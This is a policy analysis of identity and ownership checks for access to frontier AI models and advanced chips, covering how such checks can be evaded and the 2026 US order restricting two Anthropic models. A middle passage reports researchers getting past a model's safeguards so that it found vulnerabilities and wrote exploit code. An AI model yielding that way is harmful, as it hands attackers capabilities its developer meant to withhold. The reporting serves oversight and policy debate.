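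Google is much stricter about its most capable cybersecurity models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks into an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. The programme is for "high-priority defenders" such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. A partner may give access only to its internal security teams, must track their use, and can't share or resell access.

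A customer can also get a closed model through a cloud company, which may ask for much less information than the developer does. Amazon's Bedrock service requires most first-time users of Claude to fill in a form with their company's name, website, industry and intended use, but the form has no field for the company's owner. Individuals without a company website can link to a personal portfolio or project instead. AWS's *Request access to models* says that access follows "immediately" after a successful submission, so it seems unlikely that anyone reads the answers first. Amazon doesn't require the form for customers who reach Claude through a connection called bedrock-mantle.

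On that connection, Amazon decides who can use each Claude model, and it has opened several, including Fable 5, to all Bedrock customers (Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*). Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run the models. This protects customers' data, but Anthropic probably depends on Amazon to notice when a customer is breaking Anthropic's ownership ban. Amazon can draw on its own account and payment records. A cloud company can also leave the decision about access to the developer. For example, customers who use Daybreak through Amazon still need OpenAI's approval.

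| Programme | Real person? | Which organisation? | Who owns it? | Should it have this capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Photo identity document, sometimes a selfie | Official records | Not on the published list | May ask about intended use |
| Daybreak for individuals | Identity check and physical key | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Daybreak for organisations | Customer chooses which staff get access | Business check by Persona | Not stated | Yes |
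| Anthropic's verification | Photo identity document, sometimes a selfie | Name, address and registration number | Terms ban some owners, but the published list requires no proof | Some capabilities trigger the check |
| Google's Fairwind | Partner authenticates each user | Background check | Not stated | Yes |
| Amazon's form for Claude | No | Name and website, as the customer gives them | No | Customer describes the use |

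### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two models by nationality, which none of these programmes was set up to check. Anthropic had released the two, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted organisations that use its models to find and fix security flaws.

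Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer.

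The letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on a single exporter. Anthropic now needed a licence before it let any foreign person use either model anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to Just Security, a normal deemed-export application for an employee covers one person and includes a résumé. Anthropic could hardly have filed one for every foreign member of the public who wanted to use the models.

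Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its other models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that a narrow flaw in the safeguards didn't justify recalling a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

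When Anthropic later tested how dangerous the reported flaw was, every model it tried could produce the same demonstration of an attack, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from getting help they could already get from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it also says government testers found its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

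The legal basis was unusual. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied both on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. That rule covers particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreigner. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, contrary to BIS's published opinions on remote access to software.

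Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing partly that the government had exceeded its powers. Anthropic chose to negotiate. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The exemption covered only Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. For the next four days, some foreigners could use Mythos 5, but nobody outside the exemption could use the safer version.

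The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce". The government could still send a similar letter about another model.

### Why nationality is harder to check than identity

Developers check a user's identity by comparing the person with a document. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept driving licences, but most American licences don't show citizenship, and states issue them to foreigners too. A developer could accept only American passports, but that would exclude the many Americans who don't have one, as well as permanent residents, whom export rules normally treat much like citizens.

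Developers can use internet addresses to estimate where users are and exclude a country, though imperfectly. But location can't replace a check of nationality under the June order, which was based on nationality and covered a Canadian in Texas but not an American in Toronto.

Business users are even harder to verify. A hospital may have a thousand employees on one account, and only the hospital knows their nationalities. If it has built Claude into a service for patients, even the hospital may not know who is using it. Baker McKenzie advised American companies to work out which of their staff could keep using a model under a similar order. The developer would therefore be relying on its customers' records, with no easy way to find out if they were wrong.

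A developer could prepare by collecting every user's nationality in advance. Anthropic updated its privacy policy during the episode to say that it may collect citizenship and nationality data, according to HSF Kramer. But a developer that did this for every user would have to ask an enormous number of people for documents that may never be needed, and the checks would give weak protection against a foreign intelligence service, which could pay an American to open an account. North Korea has already found Americans willing to host its workers' laptops.

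### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes four commitments to the government. The company will give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards when a model significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, and assign technical staff to help with the testing. It will quickly tell the government about serious misuse and ways around its safeguards. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other companies towards a shared, voluntary security standard.

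None of these is a commitment to check users' nationality. The government had barred people by citizenship, but the agreement that followed was mostly about what the model will do for any user. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report, and says it works more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier protects against dishonest Americans as well as foreign spies, but it also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests. Anthropic sends those to an older model.

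Anthropic and several partners are also drafting a scale to rate the severity of methods for getting around the safeguards. It would measure how much new capability a method gives the user, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. If officials had agreed on such a scale beforehand, Anthropic could have shown them where Amazon's finding belonged on it, and they might have been less likely to impose a worldwide ban.

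### Access by list

Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview in April 2026 to about 40 organisations it had chosen, whereas OpenAI opened its cybersecurity tools to a wider group of verified users (Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026)). Anthropic later announced it was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries.

A short list of partners lets a developer investigate each organisation properly, including its owners. A major bank or software company is unlikely to be a front, and it has a reputation to lose. But each partner chooses which employees, and perhaps contractors, can use the restricted model, and the developer may never have heard of them. If 190 partners each gave access to 50 people, 9,500 people could use the model. One of them could use it for work that the developer never approved.

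On 26 June, two weeks after barring every foreigner, the government exempted the partners' foreign employees, in effect accepting the partners' own judgement about their staff. Mayer Brown's account of the letter mentions employees but not contractors, so a partner with a foreign contractor on its security team would have needed to ask whether the exemption applied. The Coinbase case suggests that a partner's vetting may also be weakest for contractors.

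Google's requirement that partners track each employee's use deals with part of this problem, because an investigator can then connect a suspicious request to a person. The tracking works best if the partner reviews the records regularly and tells Google what it finds. A partner may be reluctant to do that if it fears that all its employees will lose access.

### Privacy

When Anthropic introduced identity checks, some users feared that it might store their data and use it for other purposes, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* (April 2026). Anthropic says that it doesn't train models on identity data or share it for marketing, and that Persona holds the documents and selfies. Anthropic can still view them through Persona when it needs to, such as for an appeal, and may have to disclose them in response to a valid legal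 demand.

This reasonably answers the fear that Anthropic will misuse the data, but it doesn't address the risk that someone will steal it. OpenAI also uses Persona for business checks, so a single theft could expose customers of both companies. Anthropic has limited the possible damage by verifying only some users. This protects users better than any promise about encryption, but the protection would disappear if a future order required the company to know every user's nationality.

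Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Fable for 30 days to investigate misuse, a policy it admits carries "real costs" with customers. A passport check doesn't reveal what a user does afterward, but some customers might still prefer showing a passport once to having their work stored for a month.

### Wrong refusals

OpenAI has admitted to at least one mistake that affected approved users. When it corrected a fault in its verification process, it removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but didn't guarantee that they would regain access. One user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, that they had held approved access for more than a month and were now ineligible. Support staff said they couldn't restore the earlier result or change the new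 one.

Another user, ryanlldridge, had submitted a screen capture of an identity document instead of a photograph of it. The application failed and the user couldn't try again. The reply on the forum confirmed that a rejected organisation can lose the right to another attempt. A forum complaint gives only one side, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish how often it refuses genuine applicants, so outsiders can't tell how common these cases are.

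Developers have good reason not to let support staff overrule a check, because a front company would then only need to bribe or mislead one of them. Keeping the reasons for a failed check secret also makes it harder for a dishonest applicant to correct its story. But neither precaution rules out an appeal to a separate reviewer who can see the evidence. Anthropic offers several attempts at verification, a way to contact staff after that, and an appeal form for people who think it wrongly closed their account. OpenAI says that some of its checks may allow retries or appeals. It could at least guarantee a fresh review to people who lost access through its error.

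### Foreign researchers and small firms

OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and an independent researcher can't apply for Red at all. In *AWS India account not authorized when submitting Anthropic FTU form*, a developer in India says they couldn't get past Amazon's form for Claude, even after verifying their identity and payment card. The developer suspected a technical fault, and an error message isn't evidence of a policy against Indians, but the effect is much the same for someone who can't get an explanation.

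Small companies also find it harder to prove that they deserve access. A large bank has a security team, a long record and staff to fill in the forms, while a two-person security firm may have only its founders' word. OpenAI has invited non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to apply for subsidised Daybreak access (OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits*). The subsidy lowers the price, but the invitation doesn't guarantee eligibility, and the two-person firm would benefit only if it belonged to one of those groups.

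*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI, accepts that there are good arguments for giving vetted experts more access. Its main complaint is about who decides who gets access, on what published criteria, and what recourse an excluded person has. It also warns that unreliable access will push other countries towards their own models or freely downloadable Chinese ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. A developer that excludes an honest researcher in Singapore therefore loses a customer and may also lose the ability to see how that researcher uses AI, because developers can't monitor downloaded models that people run on their own computers.

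Developers can't publish everything they look for, since a front company would use it as a checklist. But they could say which kinds of organisation qualify, which countries they exclude and how long a decision takes. OpenAI already publishes some of this. The government published much less about the June order. Anthropic says the letter that shut off the two models didn't include specific details of the national security concern behind it.

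## Does the case for customer checks hold?

Much of the academic case for customer checks in AI concerns rented computing power. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that rentals are easier to control than exported chips, because a cloud company can cut a customer off at any moment. They therefore proposed that the US government make cloud companies identify anyone renting enough computing power to train a leading model. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because they thought it would cost American companies business and push China towards other suppliers.

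Under Egan and Heim's plan, the provider would count the chip-hours it bills and convert them into computing operations. It would get warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 per cent of a set threshold. At the threshold, it would have to finish its check or end the customer's access. Egan and Heim suggested starting with roughly the number of operations used to train models such as OpenAI's GPT-4, then among the best. They expected few honest customers to notice. Most use far less than that, and anyone spending tens of millions of dollars on computing power already has to negotiate with a sales team.

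*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives cloud companies a larger role, which includes securing models against theft, keeping records, verifying what customers do and cutting off those who break the rules. According to the paper, customers can fake names, addresses and apparent locations fairly easily, but the number of chips they use and for how long is very hard to hide from the company that bills them. Its proposal would check American customers as well as foreign ones, so Larkfield Cloud, the invented Delaware front, couldn't escape the checks by being American.

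Some later authors want to go further. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, make customer checks one part of a worldwide system that could halt all AI training above a set size. Others doubt that the checks can do even what Egan and Heim hoped. Applied to chips and closed models as well as rented computing power, the argument depends on five premises:

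1. The barred party has to become somebody's customer.
2. A check can find out who controls that customer.
3. The seller will carry out the check and refuse a barred customer.
4. A refused customer has no equally good substitute.
5. The gain is worth the cost to lawful users.

### Is there always a customer?

Customer checks miss anyone who never places an order, such as an insider who copies model weights, a company that trains on transcripts bought from a reseller, or someone who downloads an open model without giving a name. Heim and colleagues also warn that when a cloud company and an AI developer are the same firm or close partners, both may gain from a false report.

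The best reply is that most of these routes still require computing power. Someone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open model needs chips to run it. But a few servers may be enough to run a model for a small group, and no proposed threshold is low enough to cover so few. The first premise holds for large purchases and rentals, but not for know-how and mostly not for weights.

### Can a check find who is in control?

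Egan and Heim expected the American register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, to make shell companies less useful. The government has since exempted American companies from it. Even without that exemption, the register would not have included Larkfield's loan agreement, which gives its Chinese lender control.

A more thorough check might still find the lender. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the extra checks that banks make on risky customers, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on the owners. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a version for chip exporters. The exporter would collect the buyer's ownership chart, directors and data-centre addresses, and then use commercial software to search company filings for links to barred parties. They rate this as moderately effective, because a sophisticated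 buyer can get round it and the software depends on the quality of its data. (All their ratings are judgements, not test results.)

A seller doesn't always have to identify the hidden party, though. Egan and Heim would let a provider treat unclear funding as a warning sign and withhold access until the customer explains it. Larkfield would then have to explain where its $30 million came from. It could invent a respectable lender, but it would need someone to pose as the lender and bank records to match. An honest start-up whose foreign investor wants to avoid publicity would face the same questions, which is reasonable for an order worth millions but not for a monthly subscription.

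### Will the seller look, and refuse?

After the Super Micro charges, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, declared a "clear failure of industry self-policing" in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). This criticism is only partly fair because, if the allegations are true, the company's compliance staff did check, but two senior colleagues deceived them. A manufacturer also refused the orders placed in the names of Thai companies.

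The law gives sellers less reason to look further down the supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what happens after a distributor resells their chips unless they had "knowledge" of the diversion. Even when a seller knows who owns the buyer, it sometimes has no legal duty to refuse the sale, as with Aivres's purchases inside the United States.

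Evidence from banking suggests that penalties can change this. According to Egan and Heim, American regulators hardly enforced banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, reporting rose sharply, but customers also became more evasive. So the third premise probably depends more on enforcement than on sellers' goodwill, and it is weakest where a reseller stands between the seller and the user.

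### Can a refused customer go elsewhere?

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. RUSI says the gap has narrowed sharply and that some open models are approaching the leaders on cybersecurity tests, though closed models still reason better about the hardest exploits. Being refused an account therefore matters little to someone who wants help with ordinary programming, but it matters more to someone who wants the most capable hacking model, at least until an open model catches up.

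*Beyond Training* (2026) cites an argument that capable open models have made controls on computing power partly obsolete, because people can run them without going through a few large cloud companies. This is true for occasional use, but a company serving millions of people with an open model needs a great many chips, and training the next model takes more.

The evidence on Chinese chips is mixed. RUSI describes China's chip companies as catching up, and by one account they had taken over much of Nvidia's Chinese market by August 2026. Yet Chinese buyers were reportedly still willing to pay almost any price for Nvidia's chips. People don't usually pay a smuggler's premium when they can buy something equally good at home, so the domestic chips were probably either worse or too scarce. Moonshot's expectation that losing overseas chips would double the time between its major models also suggests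 this.

The fourth premise therefore seems true of advanced chips for now, but could become false within a few years. Among closed models, it is true only of the most capable. The substitutes may also depend partly on evasion. If Chinese developers improved their open models by distilling American ones, as US agencies say, then stopping the false accounts would also slow the development of those open models.

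### What it costs everyone else

Egan and Heim could promise a light burden because their starting threshold was so high, but DeepSeek's V3, a model at least as good as the original GPT-4, would have fallen well below it. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per active parameter for each token, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3. That is about a sixth of the computing used for GPT-4, which outside estimates put at around 2 × 10^25 operations.

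The computing power for V3's final training run would also have cost under $6 million to rent, far less than the orders Egan and Heim had in mind. They foresaw that more efficient training might require a lower threshold. But each reduction subjects more universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses to the checks.

Customer checks also raise privacy problems. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, objects that checks by cloud companies conflict with privacy rules. Heim and colleagues accept that there is a problem, since Europe's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' data to the United States. They suggest that a provider could report an allied country's customers to that country's own government. That might satisfy the courts,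 but it wouldn't satisfy customers who don't want to be reported to any government.

The balance depends mostly on the size of the sale. Suppose a proper investigation of one customer costs $10,000. That is 0.1 per cent of a $10 million order, but more than four years' revenue from a subscriber who pays $200 a month. *Beyond Training* points out that few companies train large models and their jobs run for a long time, whereas a closed model receives enormous numbers of small requests, many generated by software. The fifth premise is convincing for large orders of chips and computing power, and for the most dangerous model capabilities, but much less convincing for everyone with an account.

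### Six attempts against a well-run check

A seller who runs the check properly compares the customer's documents with independent sources and asks who is paying and where the goods will go. The check ends when the sale goes through.

| Route | Example | Would it stop the attempt? | Would it raise the cost? | Would it leave evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sham buyer | Janford Realtor, as alleged | Probably | Yes | Yes, false statements about the business |
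| Well-documented front | Larkfield | Probably not | Yes | Yes, false answers about money and control |
| Affiliate of a listed firm | Aivres buying inside the United States | No, because the law allowed the sale | Hardly | Yes, that the seller knew who owned it |
| Account network | The accounts Anthropic links to Alibaba | Some accounts | Yes | Some, if the identities are real |
| Bribed approver | A manager whom a front pays to approve it | No, if the manager controls the result | A little | Yes, a false approval with a name on it |
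| Coerced researcher | An engineer whose parents officials have threatened | No | No | No |

The customer check is most reliable against a sham buyer, who has prepared least. A government or large company that knows about the check will use a well-documented front company instead, and the seller will then depend on what it can learn after delivery.

Customer checks produce evidence that can be used in a later prosecution. If Larkfield signs a statement that no foreign company directs its purchases, a prosecutor who obtains the loan agreement can show that it lied.

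### Finding chips after the sale

In a location check, a server in a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 750 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would take at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

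A smuggler can add delay, which makes the chip look further away than it is. The checker therefore has to require a fast reply, even if the chip's owner blames a slow connection. Avellar and Grunewald list other weaknesses. A system calibrated for ordinary internet speeds can misjudge distance over a fast private line, and an attacker who controls the timing servers can falsify the result. Chips in a warehouse or on a ship don't respond at all. They still rate the method as highly effective, which seems a little generous, but it is cheap. They cite estimates of under $1 million for the software on the chips and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

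Nvidia is building such a system, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips, but has announced it as optional, and a smuggler wouldn't choose to use it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

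The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. That version gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism of its choice, which could be just "periodic" inspections with no location signal. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence. The bill's wording would allow surprise visits but not require them.

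Congress may soon pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December, before the House had voted on it. The bill includes the Chip Security Act, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had endorsed the chip measures five days before the text was published (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)). Shepardson and Freifeld report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) that the bill would require businesses to track their chips. A former White House official told them that it would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

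Inspectors can find things that a signal can't reveal, such as chips that have never been switched on. But in the Super Micro case, dummy servers were allegedly set up for inspectors to count. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether machines work and look for altered labels. A stronger test is to switch on a sample of chips and have each one authenticate itself with its built-in key, which a replica can't do. BIS has few officers to do this, though the administration has asked Congress for $450 million for the bureau in 2027, nearly twice its 2026 budget.

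BIS could also check chips without sending an inspector. Under a scheme that Avellar and Grunewald describe, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner a day or two to send those chips to the nearest American embassy or consulate. Suppose an owner has secretly moved 200 of its 1,000 chips to China. If BIS requested ten chips, the chance that the owner still had all of them would be about 0.8^10, or 11 per cent, so BIS would catch the owner roughly nine times in ten. If only 50 chips were missing, BIS would have to request about 45 to have the same chance of catching the owner.

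They think this would hardly add to the number of chips that data centres already replace. But at the supercomputing centre they cite, only about 4.5 in every thousand chips needed replacing each year, so requesting ten would triple the usual number of removals. That may be acceptable at a suspicious site, but BIS has no such scheme yet, and it would first need a register of who owns each chip.

### Linking accounts and sharing warnings

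For closed models, the equivalent of an inspection is to look for linked accounts. Anthropic already tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation so that it can act against them all at once.

Honest customers can look linked too. Students at one university may use the same internet address, and a reseller's customers may all appear to pay with one card. A developer that bans accounts over a single link will ban some honest customers, but waiting for several links gives the network more time.

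Cloud companies can add up usage more precisely. Avellar and Grunewald's formula multiplies the chips' top speed by the share of it actually used, the number of seconds and the number of chips. Suppose a company rents 700 H100s from each of three operators and runs them for 60 days. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in a common format, and 40 per cent use is a reasonable assumption, so each operator would count about 1.5 × 10^24 operations. No operator would see the total of about 4.4 × 10^24, which is more than DeepSeek needed for V3.

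The operators could find this out only by comparing records. Egan and Heim worried that American competition law might stop them, although the government said in 2014 that companies could generally share warnings about cyberattacks. Egan and Heim wanted official guidance for AI. They also suggested private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they share without seeing the rest of each other's lists. This would reveal Larkfield if Larkfield used one name everywhere, but if it used three, the operators would have to compare something else, such as the bank accounts that paid them.

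Under certain conditions, American law protects banks from liability when they share suspicions of money laundering with each other, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest something similar for cloud companies. AI developers have begun to exchange information about distillation. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) judged that work on customer checks and monitoring for computing power was moving too slowly to deal with companies that split their training between providers.

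### Liability and rewards

Congress could also make sellers responsible for more of what happens after a sale. A seller might, for example, have to show that its distributors had checked their own customers, whether or not it knew of a diversion. FDD wants stronger due-diligence laws of this general kind. Sellers would probably respond as banks have, by dropping whole groups of small or foreign customers. A rule that excused sellers who had made specified checks would reduce that risk, but it would also encourage them to make only those checks.

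Rewards for informants are better suited to catching a bribed approver, because a colleague may know about a bribe that doesn't appear in any document. Egan and Heim propose paying employees who report violations, as the United States does for money laundering. A December 2022 law guarantees money-laundering informants at least 10 per cent of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. In 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay informants a share of fines for export violations.

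A reward of a tenth of a $10 million fine would be $1 million, which might persuade a warehouse clerk to report servers that leave the day after they arrive. But the government can pay a share only of what it collects, and a front company may have no money left when investigators reach it. The reward also does little for a coerced researcher, whose relatives would still be in danger.

### Does evasion just move elsewhere?

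Sceptics argue that customer checks will change where barred parties get their computing power more than how much they get. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work over several others, or move to another country. Egan and Heim acknowledge this risk, as do Heim and colleagues, who consider a "club" in which only countries that adopted the checks could buy the best chips. The club would work only while its members made the best chips, and it could damage the American chip industry.

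Research on ordinary crime gives some reason to doubt that customer checks just push evasion elsewhere. In 2009, the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks and street lighting. They found signs that crime had moved in 26 per cent of their observations, and that nearby places had also become safer in 27 per cent. However, displacement is probably more common among companies that need thousands of chips, because they have money, staff and a deadline, whereas a burglar who finds a locked door may give up for the night.

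It also matters where customers go when checks drive them away. A Chinese company that gives up a rented cluster in Malaysia for smuggled chips becomes harder to control, but a company that splits its work from one large cluster across several small ones loses time and efficiency. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) argues that data centres big enough for the most advanced training can't be hidden, because satellites can see them and they use too much electricity. It recommends registering smaller clusters as well, tracking chips, and using whistleblowing and forensic accounting to guard against evasion.

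### Cost and delay as the aim

Avellar and Grunewald don't expect any of their measures to be impossible to evade. They think a measure is worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive, and that the costs add up when a buyer has to get past several. On this view, customer checks can be worthwhile even though Larkfield would eventually find a seller.

The cost of repeated attempts may not matter much. Suppose each seller stops 80 per cent of fronts, so a barred company needs five attempts on average, and each attempt costs $1 million and takes two months. The company would spend $5 million on attempts to get 1,000 chips that would cost about $34 million anyway, raising its bill by about 15 per cent. That would hardly put off a buyer who is already paying a smuggler's premium.

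Delay could matter more, because five attempts in a row would take ten months, by which time a competitor might have released a better model. But the company could also set up five fronts at once and lose only two months. Sellers can make that riskier for the company by sharing warnings, because if the fronts use the same lender or freight company, catching one could lead investigators to the others. If a seller keeps the results of its checks to itself, the checks therefore cause much less delay than you would expect from its refusal rate.

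How much delay is enough depends on what the government wants. If it wants American companies to stay ahead, then limiting a rival to half as many chips, and delaying them by a year, is a considerable success. If it wants to prevent anyone from training a particular kind of dangerous model, as Al Ramiah and colleagues do, then a single well-supplied front company could defeat the policy.
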